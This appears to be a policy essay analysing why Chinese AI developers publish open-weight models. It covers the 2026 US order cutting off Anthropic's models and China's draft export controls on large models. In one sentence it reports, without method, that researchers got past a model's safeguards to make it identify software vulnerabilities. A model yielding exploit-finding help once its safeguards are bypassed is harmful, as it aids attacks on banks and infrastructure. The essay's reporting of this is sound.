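The United States gave the argument a more direct test in June 2026, when it restricted access to American models as well as chips. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive security work. Three days later, the government ordered Anthropic to deny both models to foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and its own foreign staff. *US Anthropic ban is best advert for Chinese AI* (Lo, 2026) reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not quickly check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

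The US government acted after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Washington had therefore cut foreigners off from an American model over something that a Chinese model could already do. The government let a group of American organisations use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the controls entirely on 30 June. Fable was available worldwide again the next day.

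Z.ai launched GLM-5.2 the day after the shutdown. Shen (2026), in *Anthropic's AI blackout gives Zhipu GLM-5.2 a chance to shine*, reports that Tang Jie called the American restrictions "deeply regrettable" and pointed to the openness of his own company's model. Z.ai's shares rose, which Lizzi Lee, an economist at the Asia Society, took as a sign that investors had immediately seen the opportunity. Lo predicted that most foreigners shut out of the best American models would switch to cheaper Chinese ones that were "good enough".

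The episode shows why a foreign business might want a model it can download. Fable's users lost access overnight through no fault of their own, and no government could have cut off a company running GLM-5.2 on its own machines in the same way. Worry about losing access could last longer than the order did, because a customer who has seen one such order has reason to prepare for another. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), called the order an escalation in the use of export controls.

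It is harder to show that many customers switched to Chinese models because of the order banning exports of Anthropic's models. Chinese models took the lead on OpenRouter, the marketplace for hosted models, almost six weeks before the order. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* reported that the week ending 22 November was their thirtieth in a row in first place, so the run began in the week ending 3 May. China was also not the only country to benefit. *Asian AI startups launch Mythos-like models as Anthropic's export ban drags on* (Constantin, 2026) describes how Sakana AI in Tokyo and 360 Security in Beijing both launched models during the shutdown and presented them as alternatives to Anthropic's, so a customer who only wanted protection from US restrictions could have chosen the Japanese one.

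The order is also better evidence about demand than about Chinese policy. Z.ai must have trained GLM-5.2 before the order, so the model's launch cannot have been a response to it. Nothing Beijing did in those weeks shows that the order made it more committed to openness.

A month later, nearly 200 American startups asked the Trump administration not to ban Chinese open-weight models, a step it was considering. They warned that a ban would kill hundreds of startups and hand the market to Anthropic, according to *Startups urge Trump not to ban Chinese open-weight AI* (Constantin, 2026). The administration decided against the ban, though the startups' request may not have been the reason. This gives the durable-strategy view another mechanism, in which some foreign companies that come to depend on Chinese models lobby their own governments to keep those models available.

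### What the view predicts

If openness is a durable strategy, Chinese companies will probably keep publishing models close to the frontier, even when keeping their best models private would earn them more. They have kept publishing so far, most recently with Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026. But the other two explanations for China's openness are also consistent with continued publishing, as long as it still suits the companies and the authorities see no serious danger.

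If this view is right, outside pressure should also strengthen the policy. The evidence since June 2026 is mixed. Alibaba opened one of its top "Max" models in August after keeping them closed for more than a year. But in the same month Z.ai attached more conditions to GLM-5.3 than it had to GLM-5.2, and in October the Ministry of Commerce proposed licences for open-source exports. Neither step ended open release, but both were moves toward tighter control, so pressure has not simply made China more open.

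The view also contains a tension, because if a shortage of chips makes publishing attractive, the United States could weaken the policy by selling China more chips. Sun notes that the Trump administration has already decided to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip in China in return for 25 per cent of the revenue. If Chinese companies with plenty of chips stopped publishing their best models, that would suggest their openness had come from scarcity, while Luong's loops would look like the better explanation if they continued.

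### Did the state choose openness?

The main objection is that openness can suit the state without the state having chosen it. Luong leaves open whether China's approach is a real preference or an adaptation to necessity. The number of Chinese open models grew from 32 in 2022 to 337 in 2025, which Luong says corresponds with state funding and policy support. But language models took off everywhere in those years, and the American count rose from 213 to 622. Open models already outnumbered closed ones in China in 2023, two years before the State Council called for a thriving open-source ecosystem in its AI Plus opinions. DeepSeek, whose R1 did the most to make Chinese openness famous, seems to have had little state help before R1's release. Companies also had their own commercial reasons to publish their models.

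Defenders of the view can reply that the state can keep the practice going even if it didn't start it. Sun explains how the state can steer companies without giving them orders. Any company that offers generative AI to the Chinese public has to register with the authorities and submit a security assessment of more than 100 pages. By the end of 2025, 748 services had done so. Local governments also subsidise computing, and several pay more if a company uses Chinese chips. In Beijing's Yizhuang development zone, the subsidy covers 40 per cent of a company's computing bill for domestic chips and 30 per cent for others.

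Over time, companies design their models and working methods around the subsidised machines, which makes switching expensive. American export controls deepen this dependence by making the alternatives scarcer. In Sun's account, companies then try to anticipate what Beijing wants, because Beijing provides the money and the permissions.

Beijing can also coerce companies when incentives fail. Manus, a startup that makes AI agents, moved its headquarters from Beijing to Singapore in 2025, and Meta agreed to buy it for $2 billion that December. The Chinese authorities barred Manus's founders from leaving the country and, on 27 April 2026, ordered the parties to abandon the deal. Three days earlier, DeepSeek had published the weights of V4 for anyone to download. Beijing was evidently willing to stop AI technology from going abroad, so its tolerance of open release looks more like a decision than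 an oversight. However, officials already had a procedure for reviewing foreign takeovers and did not propose one for open-source exports until October.

Sun's argument supports the idea that the state backs openness, but it also implies that openness would be easier to reverse. The registration rules cover content and security, and the subsidies favour Chinese chips, but neither requires a company to publish its weights. Luong finds more direct support in the millions that governments in Beijing, Guangdong and Hangzhou have invested in open-source AI, though this is small next to the 4.5 billion yuan that Shenzhen alone has committed to digital and technology projects of all kinds. Companies that depend this heavily on the state would probably follow it if it turned against openness, and officials could use the same permits and subsidies to reward them for keeping their best models in China.

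## The view that openness is a company tactic

On the view that openness is a company tactic, Chinese developers published weights to catch up with OpenAI and other American companies, and the government endorsed the practice after it had begun to work. Developers would then become less open as they gained customers and reputations, because they would need the tactic less, even if Beijing went on praising openness.

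### Who started it

ChinaTalk's *China's AI Companies Are Going Closed Source*, a newsletter article from April 2026, makes this case most bluntly. ChatGPT had left Chinese developers far behind, and in 2023 and 2024 they won users around the world with models that were worse than the best American ones but open to varying degrees. After DeepSeek's success, other Chinese developers spent 2025 trying to match it. ChinaTalk argues that officials started writing about open source when they saw the industry finding a way out of its difficulties, and that no money to support open development followed.

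Nathan Lambert gives a similar account of how openness began in Interconnects' *On China's open source AI trajectory* (2025). He suggests that AI was probably a fringe issue for the government before DeepSeek became famous, and that companies chose openness to gain as much market share as possible, as fast as possible. "Fringe" is an exaggeration, given the State Council's 2017 plan, though that plan came too early to have steered companies towards publishing language models. Lambert differs from ChinaTalk about what happened next. He thinks Beijing adopted a strategy that was already winning China influence abroad, and might well put more effort into it.

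Meinhardt and colleagues give the state more credit, calling its role substantial but not the only reason for the models' success. The state funded the education and AI research that trained many of the engineers who now build the models, and it supported the construction of computing centres. Even so, Premier Li Qiang invited DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, to a government symposium only after the company's V3 model had attracted wide attention.

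Two companies' histories support the claim that firms made the choice. Moonshot kept its first Kimi model closed, but the model did so poorly that the company decided to publish the weights of later ones, according to Interconnected, a technology newsletter separate from Lambert's. Baidu's chief executive was one of China's strongest advocates of closed models until June 2025, when the company published the weights of Ernie 4.5. Meinhardt and colleagues link the change to pressure from rivals that already offered good models on generous terms. By April 2026, ChinaTalk notes, Baidu was keeping its newer ERNIE 5.0 closed. Official praise for open source kept growing over that period, so it cannot explain why Baidu opened up and then closed again.

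### How much the state paid

The three accounts disagree most about money, partly because they count different things as state support. ChinaTalk examines whether the state pays for open models and finds that it has only begun to support AI developers of any kind, after spending far more on chips. Meinhardt and colleagues include everything that made it easier to build models in China. They agree that the state has mostly improved conditions for open-weight development and seldom subsidised the developers directly, although some local governments now offer money to organisations that work with open-source communities.

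State-linked investors own parts of the leading startups. Z.ai grew out of Tsinghua University and has taken money from state entities as well as from Alibaba and Tencent. China Mobile, the state-owned telephone company, joined an investment of about $2 billion in Moonshot in May 2026, according to Trend Hunter's *Moonshot AI Raises $2B for Its Kimi K2.6 Product* (2026). These investors buy a share of future profits, so they have no obvious reason to want a company's main product given away.

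The state has put money into Chinese AI, but there is little sign that it has paid companies to publish their best models. Luong found local governments investing millions in open-source AI, while Moonshot raised $2 billion in a single round. Private money is also scarcer in China than in the United States. ChinaTalk estimates that Gulf investors have put about $100 million into MiniMax and Z.ai and about $15 billion into Anthropic and OpenAI. It concludes that Chinese developers will have to cover their costs from revenue, and that they will do so with closed models.

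### Why a follower publishes its weights

A new company first has to become known. According to Interconnected, hardly anyone in the United States knew of Moonshot until programmers found that its Kimi models were cheap and good at coding. By the summer of 2026, according to Fortune (2026), the American startup Cursor had used Kimi to help build its coding agent, Composer 2, and the delivery company DoorDash was giving Kimi K2.6 some of its simpler work.

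Attention helps attract investors. Meinhardt and colleagues put Moonshot's value at about $4 billion in December 2025, and in May 2026 investors valued it at over $20 billion. Its models had also improved, so openness was not the only cause. But investors mattered more to Moonshot than customers did. The $2 billion it raised in May was nearly ten times its annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of its continuing subscriptions and contracts.

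Publishing also helps a company recruit, because researchers gain standing among their peers when others can use and examine their work. It reassures foreign customers as well, since a business that would never send its data to a Chinese company's servers may be willing to run a Chinese model on its own machines.

But the developer also loses some sales to other companies that host its model. Suppose a startup sells $10 million of API access a year and would lose 40 per cent of that by publishing its model. A loss of $4 million is a small price for worldwide publicity. If its sales grow to $1 billion, the same percentage costs it $400 million, and publicity is worth less because most potential customers already know the company. A stock market listing adds pressure to stop publishing, since new shareholders will ask why the company gives away what it could sell. ChinaTalk describes Chinese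 developers rushing to list, and Interconnected predicts that Moonshot will go public before long.

A shortage of chips can delay the point at which a company would earn more by closing its models. After Moonshot released K2.5 in early 2026, some business customers offered spending commitments and prepayments worth tens of millions of dollars for priority access to its machines, as CnTechPost's *Kimi maker Moonshot's annual recurring revenue tops $100 million after K2.5 launch* (2026) reports. Because its capacity was limited, Moonshot could let other hosts serve some customers with little loss of revenue. While its models were open, its annualized revenue passed $100 million in early March and $200 million in April.

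### How an open model earns money

Alibaba can afford to give models away because it owns China's largest cloud business. The Next Web's *Alibaba unveils Qwen3.8-Max, its most capable model, closing on Moonshot in size* explains that open weights attract developers, who then tend to pay to run their work on Alibaba Cloud. Singapore's national AI programme chose Qwen3 as the basis for its main language model, and Meinhardt and colleagues think decisions like this could bring customers from across Southeast Asia to Alibaba.

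DeepSeek and Z.ai have no large cloud business of their own, so they rely more on their models working on other companies' machines. By March 2025, at least 72 Chinese local government agencies had built versions of DeepSeek's models into their systems. Developers also sell API access by the token, a short piece of text, usually at much lower prices than American companies charge. In July 2026, a million tokens of output cost $0.87 from DeepSeek V4, $4.40 from GLM-5.2 and $15 from Kimi K3, compared with $50 from Anthropic's Fable, according to Fortune.

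Moonshot has gone furthest in trying to earn money from other companies' use of its weights. Its July 2025 licence for K2 required only that very large products display the model's name, as Willison recalls. A year later, the K3 licence added the separate agreement for hosting businesses with more than $20 million in annual revenue. The full text, which Moonshot AI published with the weights, counts the total revenue of a company and all its affiliates, so a cloud provider with $30 million in revenue must sign even if only $1 million of that comes from hosting models. The rule also covers models derived from K3. A bank of any size that runs K3 only for its own staff pays nothing, and a software company can build K3 into a feature of its app without a hosting agreement.

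K3.1 Pro comes with the same condition for hosts, according to Europa Press' *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026). Products with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must also display its name.

Interconnected calls the $20 million threshold "comically low", because almost every cloud company that resells models is above it. That gives Moonshot a claim on most of the businesses that could compete with its own API. In August, Outlook Business reported that Moonshot was seeking a share of the revenue American cloud companies earn from K3.

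Alibaba followed a similar course with Qwen3.8-Max. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* reports that companies need a separate licence if they earn more than $50 million a year from hosting the model or from coding assistants built on it. In 2025, by contrast, Alibaba and DeepSeek had replaced restrictions on some earlier models with standard licences that allowed almost any use.

Such licences do little to stop anyone willing to ignore them, but they give foreign governments more power over legitimate hosts. Interconnected cites Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, who doubts that American courts would let the government ban the mere use of downloaded weights. The government could more easily block a contract with Moonshot, for instance by sanctioning the company, because a contract is plainly a business transaction.

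### Signs that companies are closing their models

Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max on 16 November 2026 and kept its weights private, which is the clearest recent sign that openness is a company tactic. Customers can use the model only through Alibaba's cloud and apps. Alibaba promised smaller versions of the series soon, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026).

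Alibaba released Qwen4-Max without open weights, as it had most earlier Qwen flagships, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Qwen3 Goes Big (and Smaller)* and *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power*. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) nevertheless contrasts the model with those earlier flagships. The exception among them was Qwen3.8-Max, perhaps because Moonshot had published Kimi K3 a week before Qwen3.8-Max launched.

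Several other companies also publish some models and keep others closed:

| Company | Weights published | Closed at launch | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Qwen3.6-27B, Qwen3.8-Max | Qwen3-Max, Qwen3.6-Plus, Qwen3.7-Max, Qwen4-Max | *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power*; *Qwen3 Goes Big (and Smaller)*; Stan |
| Baidu | Ernie 4.5 | ERNIE 5.0 | Meinhardt and colleagues; ChinaTalk |
| ByteDance | Tarsier2-Recap-7b | Seedance 2.0 | Luong; ChinaTalk |
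| Moonshot | Kimi K3, Kimi K3.1 Pro | The first Kimi | Interconnected; TechNode |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3 | GLM-5-Turbo | ChinaTalk; Lambert |

Video models are perhaps the best evidence for the company-tactic view. ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 and Kling 3.0, from the video app company Kuaishou, can compete with the best in the world, and both are closed. ByteDance published a small model that captions videos but not Seedance 2.0, which generates them. This is what we would expect if companies publish while they are behind and stop when they catch up. However, both companies own very popular video apps, so they had less need for the attention an open release brings.

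The language models released since April 2026 fit less well with the view that Chinese companies are steadily closing their models. ChinaTalk based its article on new closed models from Alibaba and Z.ai, and expected future open releases to come mostly from companies somewhat behind the best in China. DeepSeek published V4 later that month. In June, Z.ai returned to open weights with GLM-5.2, under one of the most permissive licences available, even though it had already sold shares to the public. Moonshot and Alibaba then each published their largest model yet. So the need for money did not lead China's top companies to close their models as quickly as ChinaTalk expected.

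Even after the release of the closed Qwen4-Max, China's best model may still be an open one. Alibaba said its new model beat K3.1 Pro on coding, but its own charts were less favorable. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests how well AI agents carry out tasks on the command line, Qwen4-Max scored 48.5 and Kimi K3.1 scored 67.2, as Stan reports. Alibaba did not close the model to charge high prices, since a million output tokens cost $4.50, less than half the $10 that Moonshot charges for K3.1 Pro. It more likely aimed to bring customers to its cloud, where it can sell them other services.

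Legal risk is another possible explanation. A month earlier, the Ministry of Commerce had proposed export licences for open-source AI but exempted API access, so a closed model carried less risk. That alone would not have forced Alibaba's decision, since Moonshot published K3.1 Pro under the same conditions. Commercial interests better explain the difference. Alibaba has a cloud business to protect, while Moonshot needs other companies' machines to reach many of its users. A national strategy would not by itself explain why the two companies chose differently, although the state might be content to let them.

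### What this would mean for an agreement

If openness is a company tactic, China's strongest models could become closed without a treaty. The smaller ones would probably stay open, because they cost less to train and help attract customers. That would suit a coalition that wants to limit the release of only the most capable models.

But some company will always be behind its rivals and have a reason to release its models openly. If Alibaba and Moonshot both closed their best models, a less successful rival could attract even more attention by publishing its own, because there would be fewer competing open models. A single release is enough to make a capability public, so the main effect of the closures might be to lengthen the release lag. This is the time between the first model with a given capability and the first open-weight model that matches it. A coalition could use the extra time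 to repair software or prepare other defences, but it could not count on the dangerous models staying private.

This view also suggests that Beijing might give up openness without asking for much in return. ChinaTalk expects the government to do little if companies close their models, and would be very surprised if it spent the billions needed to keep them open. If Beijing would not spend that money, it presumably does not value openness very highly. But companies have been publishing their models for their own reasons, so Beijing has not needed to pay for openness. Its spending so far does not show what it would do if they stopped, or what it would ask for if another government wanted them to stop.

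The Chinese government may also have come to value open release, even though it did not start the practice. Party outlets now use "open source" to describe much more than software. In a People's Daily commentary quoted by ChinaTalk, the political scientist Zheng Yongnian calls China's whole path of modernisation "open-source". A ban on publishing powerful models would be awkward to reconcile with that language, but officials could impose one and keep the slogan while still letting companies publish smaller models.

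The companies publish their models partly because their rivals do, so a limit that applied to every developer would hurt each of them less than closing alone. They would still react differently to a ban. Alibaba, which has its own cloud and a large customer base, might even benefit. Startups with few customers would lose their cheapest way of becoming known, and they would have the most reason to ask Beijing for compensation, perhaps as subsidised computing.

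## The view that openness lasts only while Beijing judges it safe

Chinese companies can publish their models only as long as the government lets them, so officials could end open release even if it still suited the companies and served the goals in the national plans. On this view, they would do so if a model looked too dangerous for China, and would have little reason to interfere until then. They would have to reassess the danger as the models got stronger.

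Webster made this argument in August 2026. He infers from past releases that officials found the risks acceptable, and asks what would change their minds. He traces the unsettled balance between openness and control to an older official formula. In 2014 Xi called development the foundation of security and security the precondition of development, and a key Chinese regulation on generative AI commits the state to emphasizing both equally. Webster writes that officials know the two can conflict but insist on having both. The formula also lets them tighten or relax the rules without admitting a change of policy.

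His inference is stronger for the recent releases. Officials may not have looked closely at DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025, but by the time Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights in July 2026, the commerce ministry (MOFCOM) had been talking with leading companies about limits on the most advanced models.

### What might make Beijing step in

Webster doubts the common guess that open models will one day help dissidents organise against the Communist Party and that the Party will then clamp down, because the state monitors online platforms so closely. He adds that discontent wide enough to overwhelm the state's powers of repression would threaten the Party with or without AI. A dissident could already use a small model on a laptop to help write a leaflet, and the hard part would be distributing it. A ban on new releases would not affect the small models people already have.

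Webster takes the danger of cyberattack more seriously. A model that is good at writing software can also be good at finding and exploiting flaws in it, and once its weights were public, anyone could use it to attack a Chinese bank or power company. He thinks this danger could well push Beijing towards control but evidently hadn't yet. He notes that American and British government testers had recently rated top Chinese models as significantly behind in offensive ability.

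That gap may close. Mark Witzke, who studies US-China technology policy at the University of California San Diego, told Shen (2026) of the South China Morning Post that open-weight models were approaching the cyber and biosecurity risks of Anthropic's Mythos. China might then decide, like the United States, that such models are too dangerous to release, especially openly.

Chinese authorities are deeply worried that Mythos could exploit software flaws and that Washington might use it against China, according to *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. This fear does not lead directly to a ban, because keeping Chinese weights private would not protect China from an American model. Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the security company 360, has concluded that China needs its own Mythos. If a Chinese company built one,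 Chinese defenders could use it even if the weights stayed private. Publishing the weights would let criminals and foreign spy agencies download it too, and officials would have to decide whether to allow that. Fear of Mythos could therefore lead China to develop such a model sooner but not release it openly.

Beijing could also come to see its best models as too valuable to give away, and the pressure to stop publishing them would grow as they improved relative to American ones. While Chinese models trail, OpenAI and Anthropic gain fairly little from seeing their weights. If a Chinese developer took the lead, publishing its weights would give its American rivals a better model than their own.

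China already protects its lead in other industries through its export catalogue, which lists technologies that are either prohibited from export or restricted, meaning that companies need a licence to export them. In July 2025 the government added several technologies for making lithium-ion batteries. The introduction to CSET's English translation, *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), interprets this as a sign that China is confident it leads the world in them. A solar company executive interviewed for Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) described the approach as opening up mature technologies while safeguarding advanced ones. If Beijing applied that approach to AI, developers would publish last year's models and keep this year's within China, which is nearly the opposite of what Moonshot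 and DeepSeek have been doing.

In 2026 Beijing acted several times on the worry about losing technology. It blocked Meta's purchase of Manus and investigated whether Manus and other AI startups that had gone abroad had broken export control law. In June it tightened its control over foreign deals involving Chinese technology and data. In *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article for a Chinese magazine, Rong (2026) argues that the Manus case did much to bring about the later export controls. All of these measures concerned companies that might take technology out of China or sell it abroad, and none dealt with a company that published its weights for everyone.

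### The talks of summer 2026

By June 2026 the government was discussing limits on the models themselves. On 8 July The Straits Times, citing three people familiar with the meetings, reported that the Ministry of Commerce had led meetings over the previous month with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. Officials from the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, also attended. The officials and companies discussed restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models, including some not yet released. Two of the sources said the discussions covered both closed and more open models.

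One source said officials also discussed making any leak or theft of proprietary AI technology an offence under the national security law, and restricting who may fund Chinese AI startups. Two sources said the limits on models might apply only to future ones. It was unclear when or whether the limits would take effect. The two government bodies and three companies did not answer Reuters' questions, so the details rest on anonymous accounts. MOFCOM published draft controls on large models in October, which supports the outline of those accounts.

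The same report describes a more specific scheme, which Chinese legal experts proposed at a roundtable in May. An official journal of the Supreme People's Court published a summary of their discussion. Under the scheme, developers of basic open-source tools would only have to file paperwork, while more advanced technology would need a security review. The state would bar the most sensitive frontier models from public release or restrict them to use within China.

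The scheme appeared in a court journal's summary of an expert roundtable and is not government policy. But it shows how Beijing could restrict some open releases without giving up openness as a whole. Alibaba might file a form and publish a small model the same week, while its largest model stayed in China. Most people who adapt open models would notice little, because they mostly work with small ones. The state would also take over decisions that companies now make themselves. When Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 for safety testing in August, it chose the waiting period and testing partners itself.

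### What the ministries proposed in October

On 16 October 2026, MOFCOM and the Ministry of Science and Technology issued Announcement No. 48, which proposes a list of additions to the export catalogue. The draft list has no legal force until the ministries adopt it, and MOFCOM (2026) invited comments on it until 15 November. But the announcement also requires exports of the technologies on the list to be registered, and that requirement applied from the day of the announcement.

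The draft list has 40 technologies, 23 in AI and the rest in solar power and biomedicine. The AI entries cover large models, agents (AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps), computing clusters and information processing. The ministries propose to prohibit the export of 14 of the 40 and restrict the export of the other 26.

Rong sets out the conditions for large models from the annex to the announcement. The core technology of a large model would be restricted if the model met any one of three tests:

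- its training took at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations, the basic calculations computers perform on decimal numbers;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- its capabilities rank among the top ten in the world.

The ministries would also restrict models of any size trained on what Chinese law calls "important data" and prohibit the export of any trained on "core data", a more sensitive category.

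The size test is the easiest to apply and the easiest to avoid, since a developer could stop at 1.9 trillion parameters. The compute test is harder to check from outside, because companies often don't say how much computing they used. The ranking test is the least predictable. A model might come eighth on one benchmark and fifteenth on another, and officials would have to decide which one counted. Yuyuan Tantian's *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), a post by a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, defends the thresholds as a way to spare companies from guessing what regulators want. That is reasonable for size and compute, which a company can plan in advance, but a model's ranking depends on how many better models exist when its training ends, which the company can't know beforehand.

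Unlike the two fixed thresholds, the ranking test also adjusts as models improve. In a few years many ordinary models may have taken 10²⁶ operations to train, but the ranking test will still cover only ten models. The ministry has promised to remove outdated technologies from the catalogue, so it could also raise the fixed thresholds.

A restricted model may not need a licence to reach foreign users. In CCTV News's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), a MOFCOM spokesperson said the controls depend on whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. The table shows how the draft would treat different ways of supplying a restricted model, according to the spokesperson's answers.

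| How a company supplies the model abroad | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| By API, app, website or online software service | Outside the controls |
| As a lightweight version on a user's own device | Outside the controls |
| By installing it on the company's own cloud abroad | Covered, but may qualify for an automatic licence |
| By installing it elsewhere abroad, for example on a customer's servers | Covered, with no simplified procedure promised |
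| By publishing it as open source | Covered, but with an automatic licence or similar help |
| By any route, if the technology is already public | Outside the controls |

The spokesperson said the simplified procedure would "basically" let companies export open-source releases as soon as they reported them. The same treatment would apply when Chinese companies have chips made abroad, do joint research using foreign resources or help write international standards.

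The result is odd from a security point of view. Moonshot might need an ordinary licence to give an unpublished model to one hospital in Malaysia, to run on the hospital's own machines, but it would get an automatic licence to give the same model to everyone in the world. A government mainly afraid of misuse would have made the second route harder than the first. The ministries have evidently chosen to protect open release, perhaps because Xi endorsed it or because the companies asked. Officials consulted the leading companies before publishing the draft, and Liu Jing and Liu Hongmei, two Chinese lawyers who took part in those discussions, told Yuyuan Tantian that it reflected many of the companies' concerns.

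Rong concludes that open models will face no real restriction, because the published versions are already in the public domain. This exempts the published versions of Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max, which both have more than 2 trillion parameters, and of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which ranks in the global top ten. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 also has more than 2 trillion parameters, but it is not exempt because it is closed.

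The exemption covers models whose weights were already public in October. But a new model is not public until its developer publishes it, so publishing it would need a licence under the draft, even if only an automatic one. Officials would therefore have a say before release, the last point at which an open-weight model can be controlled. The exemption also does not cover anything a company keeps back, such as the fuller version of Qwen3.8-Max that Alibaba sells through its API.

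### The entries on hacking tools

Two other entries in the draft are closer to the danger Webster had in mind. The ministries propose to prohibit exports of AI technology that generates and mutates malicious code, and to restrict exports of technology that uses AI to help find software vulnerabilities. The spokesperson said the malicious-code technology could be used against critical infrastructure, defence and core government systems, and could endanger China and all of humanity if "non-state actors" acquired it. This argument is about misuse, so it would apply equally if American companies had better technology.

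These entries might cover models that meet none of the three criteria for large models. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, well below the size threshold, yet in Z.ai's own tests it was slightly better than Mythos 5 at finding vulnerabilities. The spokesperson did not explain whether the entry on vulnerability-finding technology covers general-purpose models with that skill or only specialised tools.

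Only a few security companies would need licences under the narrow reading, but the developer of almost any strong coding model would need one under the broad reading. A model that could write and disguise new malware might even fall under the prohibition. The simplified procedure would not help its developer then because, as Liu Hongmei explained, companies can apply for permission to export restricted technologies but may not export prohibited ones at all.

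The draft is milder than the scheme the legal experts proposed in May, which included security reviews for a middle group of models and a ban on publishing the most sensitive ones. The ministries would ban release only in certain cases, such as models trained on core data, and would license other open releases almost automatically. The ministries also promise extra help with exports for joint projects among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China founded in July. This would give Beijing another way to share its models with friendly countries if it ever stopped companies from publishing them.

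### The registration duty

The draft catalogue can still change before it takes effect, but the registration duty began on 16 October. It also covers exports that companies had begun but not completed. Under MOFCOM's announcement, exporters must register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology to someone abroad, license it for use abroad, or let a foreign person or company take control of its owner. The ministry can add other situations by notice. Companies judge for themselves whether their technology is on the list.

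The registration form covers the exporter, the recipient, the destination, the intended use and the value of the deal. It suits a company selling a design to a foreign factory, but hardly suits an open release, where the recipient is anyone with an internet connection and the price is usually zero. The announcement does not list open release among the situations that require registration. The closest match is licensing a technology for use abroad, because the licence that comes with open weights lets people in other countries use them.

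The first reported cases suggest that officials apply the duty to open releases. On 22 October, six days after the announcement, Yuyuan Tantian reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered successfully. In *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says*, Stan (2026) translated this as saying that the companies had "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights". The Chinese wording is weaker. The account wrote that the two companies had gone through the registration procedure and completed their open-sourcing and overseas licensing, but it did not mention rights or approval.

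A company that registers is only telling the ministry its plans, whereas the ministry can refuse a company that needs approval. The post gives no sign that officials assessed the two companies' models and found them safe. It also doesn't name the models or include how long registration took, and neither company had confirmed the report when Stan wrote.

Companies must register until the revised catalogue takes effect. Comments closed on 15 November, but it is unclear whether the ministries have since adopted a final version. If they have not, companies must still register, and the promised automatic licences are not yet available.

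### Kimi K3.1 Pro as a test case

Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro after the registration duty began. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, 40 per cent above the size threshold. Its size alone would make it a restricted model under the draft, which requires a model to meet only one of three tests.

The compute test gives a different result. A common rule of thumb puts the computing needed to train a model at

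*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

where *C* is the number of floating-point operations, *N* is the number of active parameters and *D* is the number of tokens in the training data. The 6 comes from two steps. To process a token, the model performs about two operations for each active parameter, a multiplication and an addition. To learn from the token, it performs about four more.

K3.1 Pro has a reported 104 billion active parameters, so each training token takes about 6 × 104 billion, or 624 billion, operations. At that rate, training would reach the threshold of 10²⁶ operations after about 160 trillion tokens. A run of 40 trillion tokens would use about a quarter of that many operations.

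The gap between the tests comes from the model's mixture-of-experts design. If all 2.8 trillion parameters were active, the model would meet the compute test's threshold after training on about 6 trillion tokens. Chinese developers use this design partly to save computing, but the draft's size test counts all parameters, active or not. The next table shows the same calculation for other recent Chinese open-weight models.

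| Model | Total parameters | Passes the size test? | Active parameters | Training tokens needed to pass the compute test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | Yes | About 104 billion | About 160 trillion |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 2.4 trillion | Yes | 95 billion | About 175 trillion |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | No | 49 billion | About 340 trillion |
| GLM-5.3 | 753 billion | No | 40 billion | About 417 trillion |

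These figures are rough. The rule works best for the main stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers often follow this with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes many answers and learns from the better ones, and the rule leaves out the computing used to write them. K3.1 Pro is also a further-trained version of K3, so officials would have to decide whether to count the computing that went into both. Still, the estimate is only a quarter of the threshold, and the rule's error would have to be far larger than normal for the model to reach it.

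It is not publicly known whether Moonshot registered K3.1 Pro. Yuyuan Tantian named only DeepSeek and MiniMax, but its post appeared almost two weeks before Moonshot published the weights, so the omission is weak evidence either way. Moonshot apparently should have registered, because the model passes the size test and its licence lets people abroad use it. Moonshot might have argued that the technology was already public, since it had released K3 in July and K3.1 Pro has the same number of parameters, but the new weights were not public until November.

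If Moonshot did register, the ministry let the world's leading open-weight model be released within three weeks of starting the new system, which would make the procedure very light. If it did not, officials either accepted that it didn't need to or failed to enforce the rule. Either way, Moonshot had announced the date in advance, so Beijing knew the release was coming and let it go ahead.

### A formality or a switch

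The new system could be little more than paperwork. The ministry has promised that companies can export open-source technology almost as soon as they report it, and it says the great majority of AI technologies will stay free to export. Yuyuan Tantian points out that the spokesperson said more about what the rules don't control than about what they do. On this reading, the ministry mainly wants to know what companies are exporting. The catalogue has been revised regularly since 2001, and officials describe this revision as routine.

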